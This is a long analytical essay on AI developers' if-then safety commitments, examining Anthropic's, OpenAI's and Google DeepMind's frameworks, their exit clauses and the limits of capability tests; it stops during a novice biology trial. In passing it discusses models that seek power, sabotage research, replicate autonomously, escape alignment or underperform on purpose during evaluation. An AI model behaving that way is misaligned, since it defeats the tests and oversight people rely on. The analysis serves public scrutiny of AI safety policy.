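# What if-then AI safety commitments assume, and how to judge whether they would hold

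## What an if-then safety commitment is and what it assumes

An if-then safety commitment is a promise that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer makes about models it has not built yet. The developer names in advance a dangerous ability and the safeguards that a model with that ability would need. Holden Karnofsky, who helped work out the idea in 2023, summarized the promise in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Delaying deployment means not letting people use the model yet, and delaying development means pausing its further training or the training of its successors.

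Companies have made most of these promises voluntarily, though Karnofsky meant the formula for regulators too. In the last part of the formula, the developer pledges to pause if it reaches X before Y is finished, and to wait until Y is in place.

### A worked example

Karnofsky's example is help making a biological or chemical weapon. Few people have the skill to make one, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace a human expert adviser would give that skill to anyone with access to it, including people who want to make such a weapon.

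The next step is to say how much help is too much. Karnofsky sets the capability threshold, which he calls a "tripwire", at the point where the model can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. These details matter because a threshold such as "significantly helps a non-expert" lets every tester decide what counts.

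Testers then have to find out whether a given model has reached that capability. The most direct experiment would give novices basic equipment and the model, give a control group everything except the model, and compare how many in each group produced a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment because it could produce a real weapon. Testers could instead have volunteers work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over chat to learn where advice helps most. The cheapest capability evaluation, and the most common one when Karnofsky wrote, is a set of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails the questions is very unlikely to be able to coach a novice through the laboratory work, but passing doesn't show that a model can.

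*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes the "limit eval" as a backstop for that second situation. A limit eval is the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. In this case, the model would have to walk an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it passes, no practical way remains to show that it is below the threshold, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should act as though it may well be above it.

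Because the tests are rough and models improve in jumps, the alarm has to go off before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, planned in its first policy to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale that also accounts for better algorithms. It aimed to set the alarm a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just below the alarm at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below the dangerous level, if Anthropic had judged the factor of six correctly.

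This threshold requires two safeguards. The model must reliably withhold the advice, even from determined users, which is hard because people keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get around a model's trained refusals. The developer must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, securely enough that terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. If the developer cannot do both, it should not deploy such a model or even keep a copy. In practice, Karnofsky notes, that probably means pausing development at the warning signs, before the model reaches the threshold.

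Anthropic (2026) reports that in May 2025 it turned on safeguards against the threat in this example, and that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests isn't strong evidence that it is high.

### Where the idea came from, and why it had two audiences

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) contains a plan for such a promise. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) dates the first full policy to September 19, 2023. A week later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, published the general case for such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. The dates are weak evidence of who thought of the idea first, since METR had already been consulting with several parties and Karnofsky had been working with METR.

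METR said a good policy should cover five things: the observations that would indicate further scaling is unsafe, the protections needed, the procedures for catching early warning signs, the response if protections lag (including readiness to pause), and a way for outsiders to check that the developer does all this. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar frameworks. They committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, to not developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

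The conditional form was meant to win support for the same policy from two opposing camps. Some people in 2023 wanted a moratorium on AI development. Others thought it was too early to worry and that researchers needed more advanced systems to understand the dangers. METR argued that both should support the policies, because development would halt if dangerous capabilities appeared and otherwise continue. People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will reach the threshold can still agree on what should happen if it does. METR added an important condition, that the evaluations be sufficiently accurate.

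Karnofsky agreed with the first camp but backed the compromise anyway. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 percent if developers built it soon on roughly the existing course. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a global pause backed by regulation. But he doubted that a big coalition would form around that, and he feared a patchy version. For instance, a ban on large training runs might leave algorithms and hardware free to improve, so that progress would leap ahead once the ban ended. One reader objected that surveys already showed considerable public support for a strongly enforced pause. Another replied that a lasting pause would require dismantling the chip industry, and that the support would not survive that. Karnofsky also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial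 interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He has worked at Anthropic full-time since January 2025. These ties are relevant because so much of the public reasoning behind these commitments is his.

METR wrote that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient to contain the risks, and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It revised the paragraph saying this in October 2023, after readers worried that it was offering them as a substitute. Karnofsky agreed in the Carnegie Endowment primer, where he called for regulation and probably international coordination in the long run, and warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

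It is less clear how much anyone expected the pause itself. As Anthropic moved away from hard commitments, Karnofsky (2026) looked back in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and listed three original goals: to make developers hurry with safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, in which METR told both camps to expect a halt if dangerous capabilities appeared. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company may work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own published standard, and that pressure does some good even if nobody ever pauses. But anyone who relies on the commitment for protection from a dangerous model needs the pause to happen when the safeguards are late.

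### The chain of assumptions

Taken as protection, the commitment rests on six assumptions.

1. The developer foresaw the threat. A threshold covers only a danger that somebody thought of and wrote down. Karnofsky concedes that the most important risks may turn out to be ones nobody has considered, and that harms which build up through many small incidents suit the format badly. A miss here need not be total, since strong security for model weights helps against many threats at once.

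2. The test can find the capability. Testers have to work to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools and further training, which the field calls elicitation, and a half-hearted effort produces a false all-clear. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. METR was unsure in 2023 whether anyone could build tests that catch early signs without constantly sounding false alarms.

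3. The warning comes early enough. The time between the alarm and the dangerous level has to exceed the time that the safeguards take to build. A model can also gain ability after its test, when people find better ways of using it.

4. The safeguards can be built. Karnofsky lists three that might be very hard: refusals that hold up against determined users, security that keeps out well-equipped thieves, and assurance against models that seek power their developers never meant them to have. On the last he wrote that it was not clear how or when anyone could provide it reliably. METR accepted that for some capabilities, such as automating AI research itself, a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

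5. The developer stops if the safeguards are not ready. Under a voluntary policy, the company that judges whether it has crossed the threshold is also the company that loses money by stopping. Karnofsky expected long-run success to depend on qualified outside auditors and on regulation.

6. Rivals do not cancel the benefit. If cautious developers slow down while incautious ones carry on, the dangerous model arrives anyway, and the wrong people have it. METR's remedy was an exit clause. A developer could keep scaling if it found the risk from others unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, so long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. This answers a real problem and weakens the fifth assumption at the same time.

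The protection fails if any one of these fails, and a chain of fairly good odds gets worse quickly. Write A1 to A6 for the six assumptions. The chance that all of them hold is

P(A1) × P(A2 given A1) × … × P(A6 given A1 to A5).

If every factor were 0.9, the product would be about 0.53. The 0.9 is only illustrative, and real values would differ between threats. The factors must be conditional probabilities because the links affect one another. For example, a late warning leaves less time to prepare safeguards, so the pause lasts longer and the developer falls further behind rivals that keep going.

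### Three cases of alignment difficulty

For the weapons example, the safeguards are mostly filters and security measures. METR's second example in 2023 was a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles in the wild, which METR called autonomous replication and adaptation. Handling such a model safely takes more, including very good security and, in the longer run, perhaps also assurance of alignment, meaning good grounds to believe that the system does what its developers intend. Nobody knows how much work that will take. This unknown is called alignment difficulty, and it is usually divided into easy, intermediate and hard cases.

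In the easy case, which Anthropic called the optimistic scenario, existing safety methods are largely sufficient. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes it toward the ones they prefer. Another is Constitutional AI, in which a model supplies much of that feedback, guided by written principles. Misuse, automation and shifts in international power are still dangers, but safety techniques are very unlikely to fail in a way that causes a catastrophe.

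In the intermediate case, such a catastrophe is plausible but can be prevented with a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the hard case, which Anthropic calls the pessimistic scenario, the problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot control a system more capable than themselves or give it values, so nobody should build one. Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" version, in which the world might halt AI progress while safety research continues.

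Martin (2023), in *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, divides the same spectrum into finer levels, ranked by the technique that would be enough to align AI powerful enough to transform the world. Ordinary methods work at levels 1 to 3. Past level 3, Martin assumes, following the researcher Ajeya Cotra, that a model which understands its own situation and earns perfect human ratings has probably learned to produce what the raters want to see, so good behaviour is no longer good evidence of alignment. Levels 4 to 7 therefore require stronger tools, in this order: AI-assisted supervision, AI help with alignment research, inspection of the model's internal workings, and contained experiments on systems that might be catastrophic if they escaped.

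For levels above 7, Martin assumes what the researcher Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn, in which systems suddenly become so much more capable that they escape every attempt to align them. At level 8 only a theory worked out beforehand would help, at level 9 developers would have to abandon deep learning, and at level 10 alignment is impossible. Anthropic's "unsolvable" matches level 10 best. At levels 8 and 9 a solution is still possible but might be decades away, so the hard case could mean waiting a very long time or forever.

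The boundaries after levels 3 and 7 are the useful part of the scale, and the exact ranks deserve little weight. John Wentworth argued in a comment that human feedback directly selects for answers that fool the rater, and he would have placed plain prompting above both standard training methods. Martin disagreed, but told another commenter that the scale was an "unscientific" aid for people in governance and strategy.

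Experts still disagree about which case is real. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation. Evidence from current models may not settle the question. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concluded that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not.

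## How to read what a developer has promised and when it may set the promise aside

The wording of a commitment determines what its developer has to do, and it varies a lot between companies and years. One developer may have promised to stop training a dangerous model, while another has promised to publish a report about it. Most of the text in a safety framework describes intentions and procedures, so the promise can be hard to find. Five questions help a reader find it.

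1. What sets off the action? The best answer is an ability that a tester could recognize in one identifiable model. Some thresholds instead concern how heavily a company relies on its models, or how fast AI as a whole is improving, and these leave more to judgement.

2. Who decides that the developer has reached that point? Find the person or body with the final word. Then check whether anyone outside the company can force a decision or can only comment on one.

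3. What must follow? Safeguards, a halt to deployment and a halt to training are separate promises. A company that holds back a release may go on using the model internally, which does nothing to stop a thief who wants the weights or a model that sabotages its developer's research. The verbs matter too. "We will delay" is a commitment, whereas a company that "would strongly consider pausing" has committed itself only to thinking about it.

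4. What permits an exception? Exit clauses usually concern careless rivals, and a company rarely knows much about its rivals' unreleased models. So look at what happens when it doesn't know. If the promise holds unless the developer can show that a rival is reckless, ignorance leaves the promise in force. If the promise holds only when the developer can show that its rivals are careful or far behind, ignorance releases the developer.

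5. Who can change the text, and how fast? A rule that a company can rewrite overnight gives little protection on the day the rule becomes expensive.

### Anthropic's pause pledge from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes its first version, from September 2023, as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks at acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

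Even in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the 2024 version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that its own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

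Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeats the pledge word for word, but by then the company had rewritten much of what the pledge referred to. In October 2024 it turned its autonomous replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing but no longer for stronger safeguards. It also dropped the sixfold safety margin below the dangerous level because, it said, the science of testing could not support a precise figure, and it extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken some of the old rules. One round of tests ran three days late, some tests lacked basic elicitation, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

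In version 2.2, dated May 2025, Anthropic made a similar change to its safeguards against the biological weapons threat, known as ASL-3. They no longer have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than theft by a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but a reader who compared only the main pledge in each version would have missed this change and all the earlier ones.

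Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, removed the pledge itself. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". A new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals for safety work, but Anthropic says these are "not hard commitments".

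In exchange, Anthropic committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks, and admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution looks small next to that of rivals' models. The new policy focuses more on disclosure to outsiders than the earlier one did, and less on what Anthropic will do.

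### What Anthropic promises now

The latest version that Anthropic lists, 3.4 (effective July 8, 2026), has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that could help people with basic technical training and one for AI that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists. The third covers AI systems that a company trusts so widely that they could sabotage its work. The fourth covers automated research and development (R&D), which for now means AI research.

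For each threshold, Anthropic gives both its own plan and its recommendation for the industry, and the two can differ greatly. At the automated R&D threshold, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even thieves backed by top-tier states could not steal the weights, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse the models, and that the models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess its models' alignment systematically, get better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug-bounty programs, and report on all of this. These measures are substantial, but Anthropic could carry out all of them and still be unable to make the strong argument it recommends.

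Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, afterwards. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models pose the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve, and Anthropic must publish how its models compare with competitors', how the world benefits from its continuing, and what it has done to seek regulation. Outside reviewers can criticize a Risk Report in public but cannot overrule it.

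The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, which covers competitors. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the automated R&D threshold. There is no promise to delay for either weapons threshold.

In one scenario, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It promises then to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment while it lacks one, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic doesn't define a significant lead, and its lead would shrink during a pause. If the lead is six months and the safeguards take a year, the promise would lapse about halfway through that work, or sooner if a rival sped up.

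In another scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then delay until it matches their overall standard. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that is within Anthropic's means, Anthropic commits to a significant effort but not necessarily to a delay.

The two delay promises can be combined in a short formula. Let H mean that Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, L that it has clear evidence of being well ahead, and S that it has strong evidence that all its close competitors are safe. A delay is promised only if

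H and (L or S).

A single close rival with weak safeguards makes both L and S false. A lack of good information does too, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough to tell which scenario applies. The promises therefore lapse in the situation that worried people most in 2023, a tight race in which at least one company is careless. In version 3.1 Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, as any company is without a policy, and it now says it would strongly consider doing so.

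### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic would meet its automated R&D threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet the threshold if AI progress doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to bring still faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, which squares the yearly multiple because progress compounds. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, the effective gain is 9-fold, and a year at double pace brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

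*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the share prospectus that Anthropic amended on November 10, in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, in the technical report on its newest released model, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold.

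Both statements can be true, but together they expose a gap in Appendix A. Its promises depend on a highly capable model, and a trend can appear across many models without any one of them being highly capable. Anthropic can therefore declare the threshold met while the promise to delay applies to no model. Even if a model were highly capable, the promise would also depend on the evidence about rivals. According to Zinner, the company was still "evaluating the implications".

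It was just as awkward that Anthropic had the final word on whether the threshold had been crossed, since well-informed people disagreed. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned the other way. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' longer investigation and concluded that Anthropic had crossed it.

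### OpenAI's competitor clause and Google DeepMind's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets a High and a Critical capability level in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. At Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule the decision.

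OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, places the company's Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. A tester can recognize this ability much more easily than a doubling in the pace of progress.

OpenAI's exit clause lets it lower its own safeguard requirements if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

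OpenAI itself judges whether all of these conditions are met, and two of them are easier to meet than they look. Once a dangerous and poorly guarded model is available to everyone, almost any further model adds little to the overall risk. And if the rival has no safeguards at all, even poor safeguards at OpenAI would be more protective. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made it.

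OpenAI's clause also differs from Anthropic's Appendix A in what applies when the developer doesn't know how careful its rivals are. OpenAI's full requirements stand until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, and Anthropic's 2024 footnote worked in roughly the same way. In version 3, no promise to delay takes effect until Anthropic has established something reassuring about its rivals, so it can carry on without invoking an exception or announcing anything.

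The April 2025 text may not last. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that in many cases date from 2023. On November 18 the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it contains, tests and monitors its models, but the rewritten framework does not seem to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI is therefore replacing its rules while it has a model at the highest level they define. The new rules could be stricter, since the company also announced tougher safeguards in August, but the same five questions will apply to them.

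Google DeepMind's framework, which it revised twice in 2025, uses Critical Capability Levels, with alert thresholds meant to be triggered before a model reaches those levels. Its main promise is that a model at a critical level will become generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. The September 2025 revision extended such reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The framework also has a broad exception. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones, but unlike OpenAI, it gave no test for deciding when other developers have failed to do so.

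| Question | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the action? | Four thresholds, but promises to delay apply only to automated R&D | High or Critical capability in three areas | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts |
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if the case leans on rivals' risks | Company leadership, with a board committee able to overrule | Internal governance bodies |
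| What must follow? | Planned safeguards and public reports; delay in two scenarios | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | An accepted safety case before general release |
| What permits an exception? | No exception needed if a close rival is careless or unknown, because no promise to delay applies | A rival's confirmed lack of comparable safeguards, with conditions | Other developers' failure to adopt similar measures |
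| Who can change the text? | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, after internal review | The company |

On paper, OpenAI's Critical level carries the clearest promise to halt training. That says nothing about which company would be likelier to stop.

### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Anthropic gave a collective-action argument for version 3. It wrote that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

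The argument supports letting Anthropic set its promise aside in some cases, but the 2024 footnote already let it lower its requirements if a careless rival caught up, provided it admitted the risk and lobbied for regulation. So the argument doesn't justify letting the promise also lapse when Anthropic merely lacks evidence about its rivals.

It also fits poorly with how the company's chief executive thinks good practice spreads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that Anthropic sets off a "Race to the Top", in which recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies soon become more interested in adopting it. He calls such effects very strong. If they are, one company's pause might lead others to pause too. Amodei could answer that a company has the most influence when it is ahead, which would fit the promise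 to delay while Anthropic has a lead. Rivals would also give up far more by copying a pause than by copying most of the practices that recruits admire.

Anthropic's other reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, and its own record supports this. Two weeks before version 3.0, it ruled that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A company that promises to stop at a threshold it cannot locate will either stop too early or be tempted to decide that it has not reached the threshold yet. Version 3 did not make the threshold easier to locate. Anthropic revised its new R&D threshold in April and again in July, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3 did change the consequences of a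 wrong ruling, because crossing the threshold no longer requires a pause by itself.

Karnofsky defended the change and correctly pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision. Anyone who read version 1.0 could see that the text might change, because it included an update process that required the board's approval and a public record of changes before they took effect.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that other people had relied on the promise, and there is good evidence that some had reason to. In 2023, METR had offered supporters of a moratorium the prospect of a halt. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and the pause pledge was among the best known of these. A right to revise protects the company from the charge of breaking its word, but people who gave years of work or political support because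 of the old wording can't get them back.

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a longer list of complaints. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin charged that version 3 abandons the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or influence, including aggressive filtering of biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that they did, though he suspects that other considerations forced some of them. These decisions are evidence about the character of the people in charge, but an if-then commitment was supposed to let outsiders depend on that character a little less.

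### What a revisable promise can commit anyone to

Ordinarily, only the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a sovereign is therefore not bound by his own laws, because someone who is obligated only to himself can release himself at will. A voluntary safety policy comes close to this, since the developer writes it, interprets it and can amend it.

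A written promise commits the developer to something while it is in force. The company has to follow it, change it in public or get caught breaking it, and each of these creates difficulties with staff, customers and regulators. How serious those difficulties are depends on how hard the promise is to change.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It issued five versions between February 24 and July 8, 2026, about one every five weeks.

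Some of these revisions changed the thresholds. In May, Anthropic rewrote the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" a capable team to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording raises the bar by requiring a model that can substitute for a scarce specialist, but lowers it by counting weapons whose effects would only be comparable to COVID-19. In July, Anthropic specified that the R&D threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady, and explained that it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. There is a case for each edit, but each changed when the company's plans apply.

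The Trust is the main internal check. It has only a right to be consulted on the policy, but NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that it can appoint four of the seven directors, which gives it indirect power over the policy. However, all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over whether to hold back a model. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) reads the company's prospectus the same way.

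Law can make a published promise harder to abandon. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic complies through a document separate from its main policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Calvin calls that document weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes the separate document as proof that a company will write one text for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on catastrophic risks and meet legal duties elsewhere. Whatever the reason for having two documents, a reader needs to know which one a court could enforce.

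Some promises are in neither. In an essay on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day promise is firmer than Appendix A in that it specifies an action and a duration and does not depend on competitors. But it came after version 3.4, and Amodei describes such measures as steps Anthropic hopes to formalize over time.

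Amodei also writes that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out, or why he would then stop. The five questions lead to the same objection. The trigger is a change in what the company believes, the company itself decides whether its belief has changed, and nobody else can hold it to that decision.

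## How to check whether the tests can find a dangerous capability

Most of the thresholds described so far take effect only when somebody tests a model and finds the dangerous capability. So a developer with poor tests can make an admirable commitment and never have to act on it. To judge the tests, a reader has to ask what must be true for a reassuring result to be correct.

*Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes capability evaluations as four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safe "proxy tasks" that stand in for the harmful ones, try to get the model to do the proxy tasks, and call for action if it succeeds. If it fails, the evaluators infer that it can't do the harmful tasks either. This inference assumes that they considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails a proxy task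 would also fail the real one, and that they got the model to show what it can do.

### Why misuse is easier to test than a model acting alone

To justify assuming that its tests cover all the threats from misuse, a developer would have to show that its evaluators can find every route to harm that a malicious person could find. This is hard when that person works for a government, but developers already consult experts on weapons and crime, who can help. A model acting on its own may notice routes that no human has thought of, and consulting more people doesn't help much with that.

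The proxy assumption is that a model must be able to do the proxy task to do the real one. If there is another way to do the harm, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the assumption for misuse if they understand the threat as well as the attackers do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify it for autonomous models, which might cause harm by methods unlike a human's that don't require being able to do the proxy tasks.

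OpenAI's biology tests show how hard it is to establish that a task is necessary for a dangerous capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety testing of the model, describes four tests of whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. In one, the model has to find and fix errors planted in published laboratory procedures. Astra scored 45 percent, even with its refusals counted as correct answers, which is below OpenAI's warning level of 54 percent. It exceeded the warning level on the other three tests. If fixing such errors were necessary for helping a novice, the low score alone would have been enough to conclude that Astra couldn't provide that help. OpenAI still gave Astra its High rating for biology. That was sensible, but it implies that the company doesn't consider the skill necessary. If the skill isn't necessary, a low score on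 this test is weak evidence that a model is safe.

Some proxies also measure the wrong thing. In an older protein test, a label left in the test's software let unfinished versions of the model work out how many correct answers to expect. In a DNA design test, OpenAI graded the answers against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results, so a higher score might have meant only a better imitation of that model's mistakes. OpenAI disclosed both flaws and is retiring both tests.

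To test whether a model's dangerous capabilities can be elicited, developers can give evaluators more access than attackers would have. Evaluators get a version of the model without safety training and can train it further, while the public gets only monitored access. If the evaluators can't get dangerous help out of the model, an attacker with less access probably can't either. This argument fails if someone steals the weights. It also doesn't apply when the worry is a model acting alone, because there is no attacker to compare with the evaluators. Evaluators then have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, but they may not know the best technique, or the model may underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart call it unclear how anyone could justify assuming that evaluators have come close to that limit.

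Even simple elicitation problems can decide a result. One of OpenAI's four tests has 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and a warning level of 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent, which would suggest that it is safe, but it had refused many of the questions. If OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, the score rises to 90 percent, which is above the warning level. OpenAI reports both scores and uses the higher one, which is the right choice if the concern is what the model knows.

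A defender of autonomy tests could reply that present models mostly work in recognizably human ways. It's hard to see how a model could copy itself to new servers and pay for them without ordinary software skills, so a model that fails at ordinary software tasks probably can't do this either. I think that was a good reply for the models of 2023.

This argument has less force now that models do long software tasks well, because a test that a model passes can no longer show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Not every developer has tested for this, either. In July 2025 an online critique, *ChatGPT Agent*, said that OpenAI seemed to treat autonomy as the main ability that should trigger safeguards against misalignment, but did not seem to measure it.

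Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They also think nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems, so the rule would probably stop frontier development if applied strictly. A reader who rejects that conclusion can still use their list of assumptions. When a developer reports that a model is below a threshold, the reader can ask which proxy task the model failed and why a dangerous model would have had to pass it.

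### How little a null result can rule out

Karnofsky suggested testing whether AI helps novices by having volunteers do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these, 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught either group the laboratory techniques.

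The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

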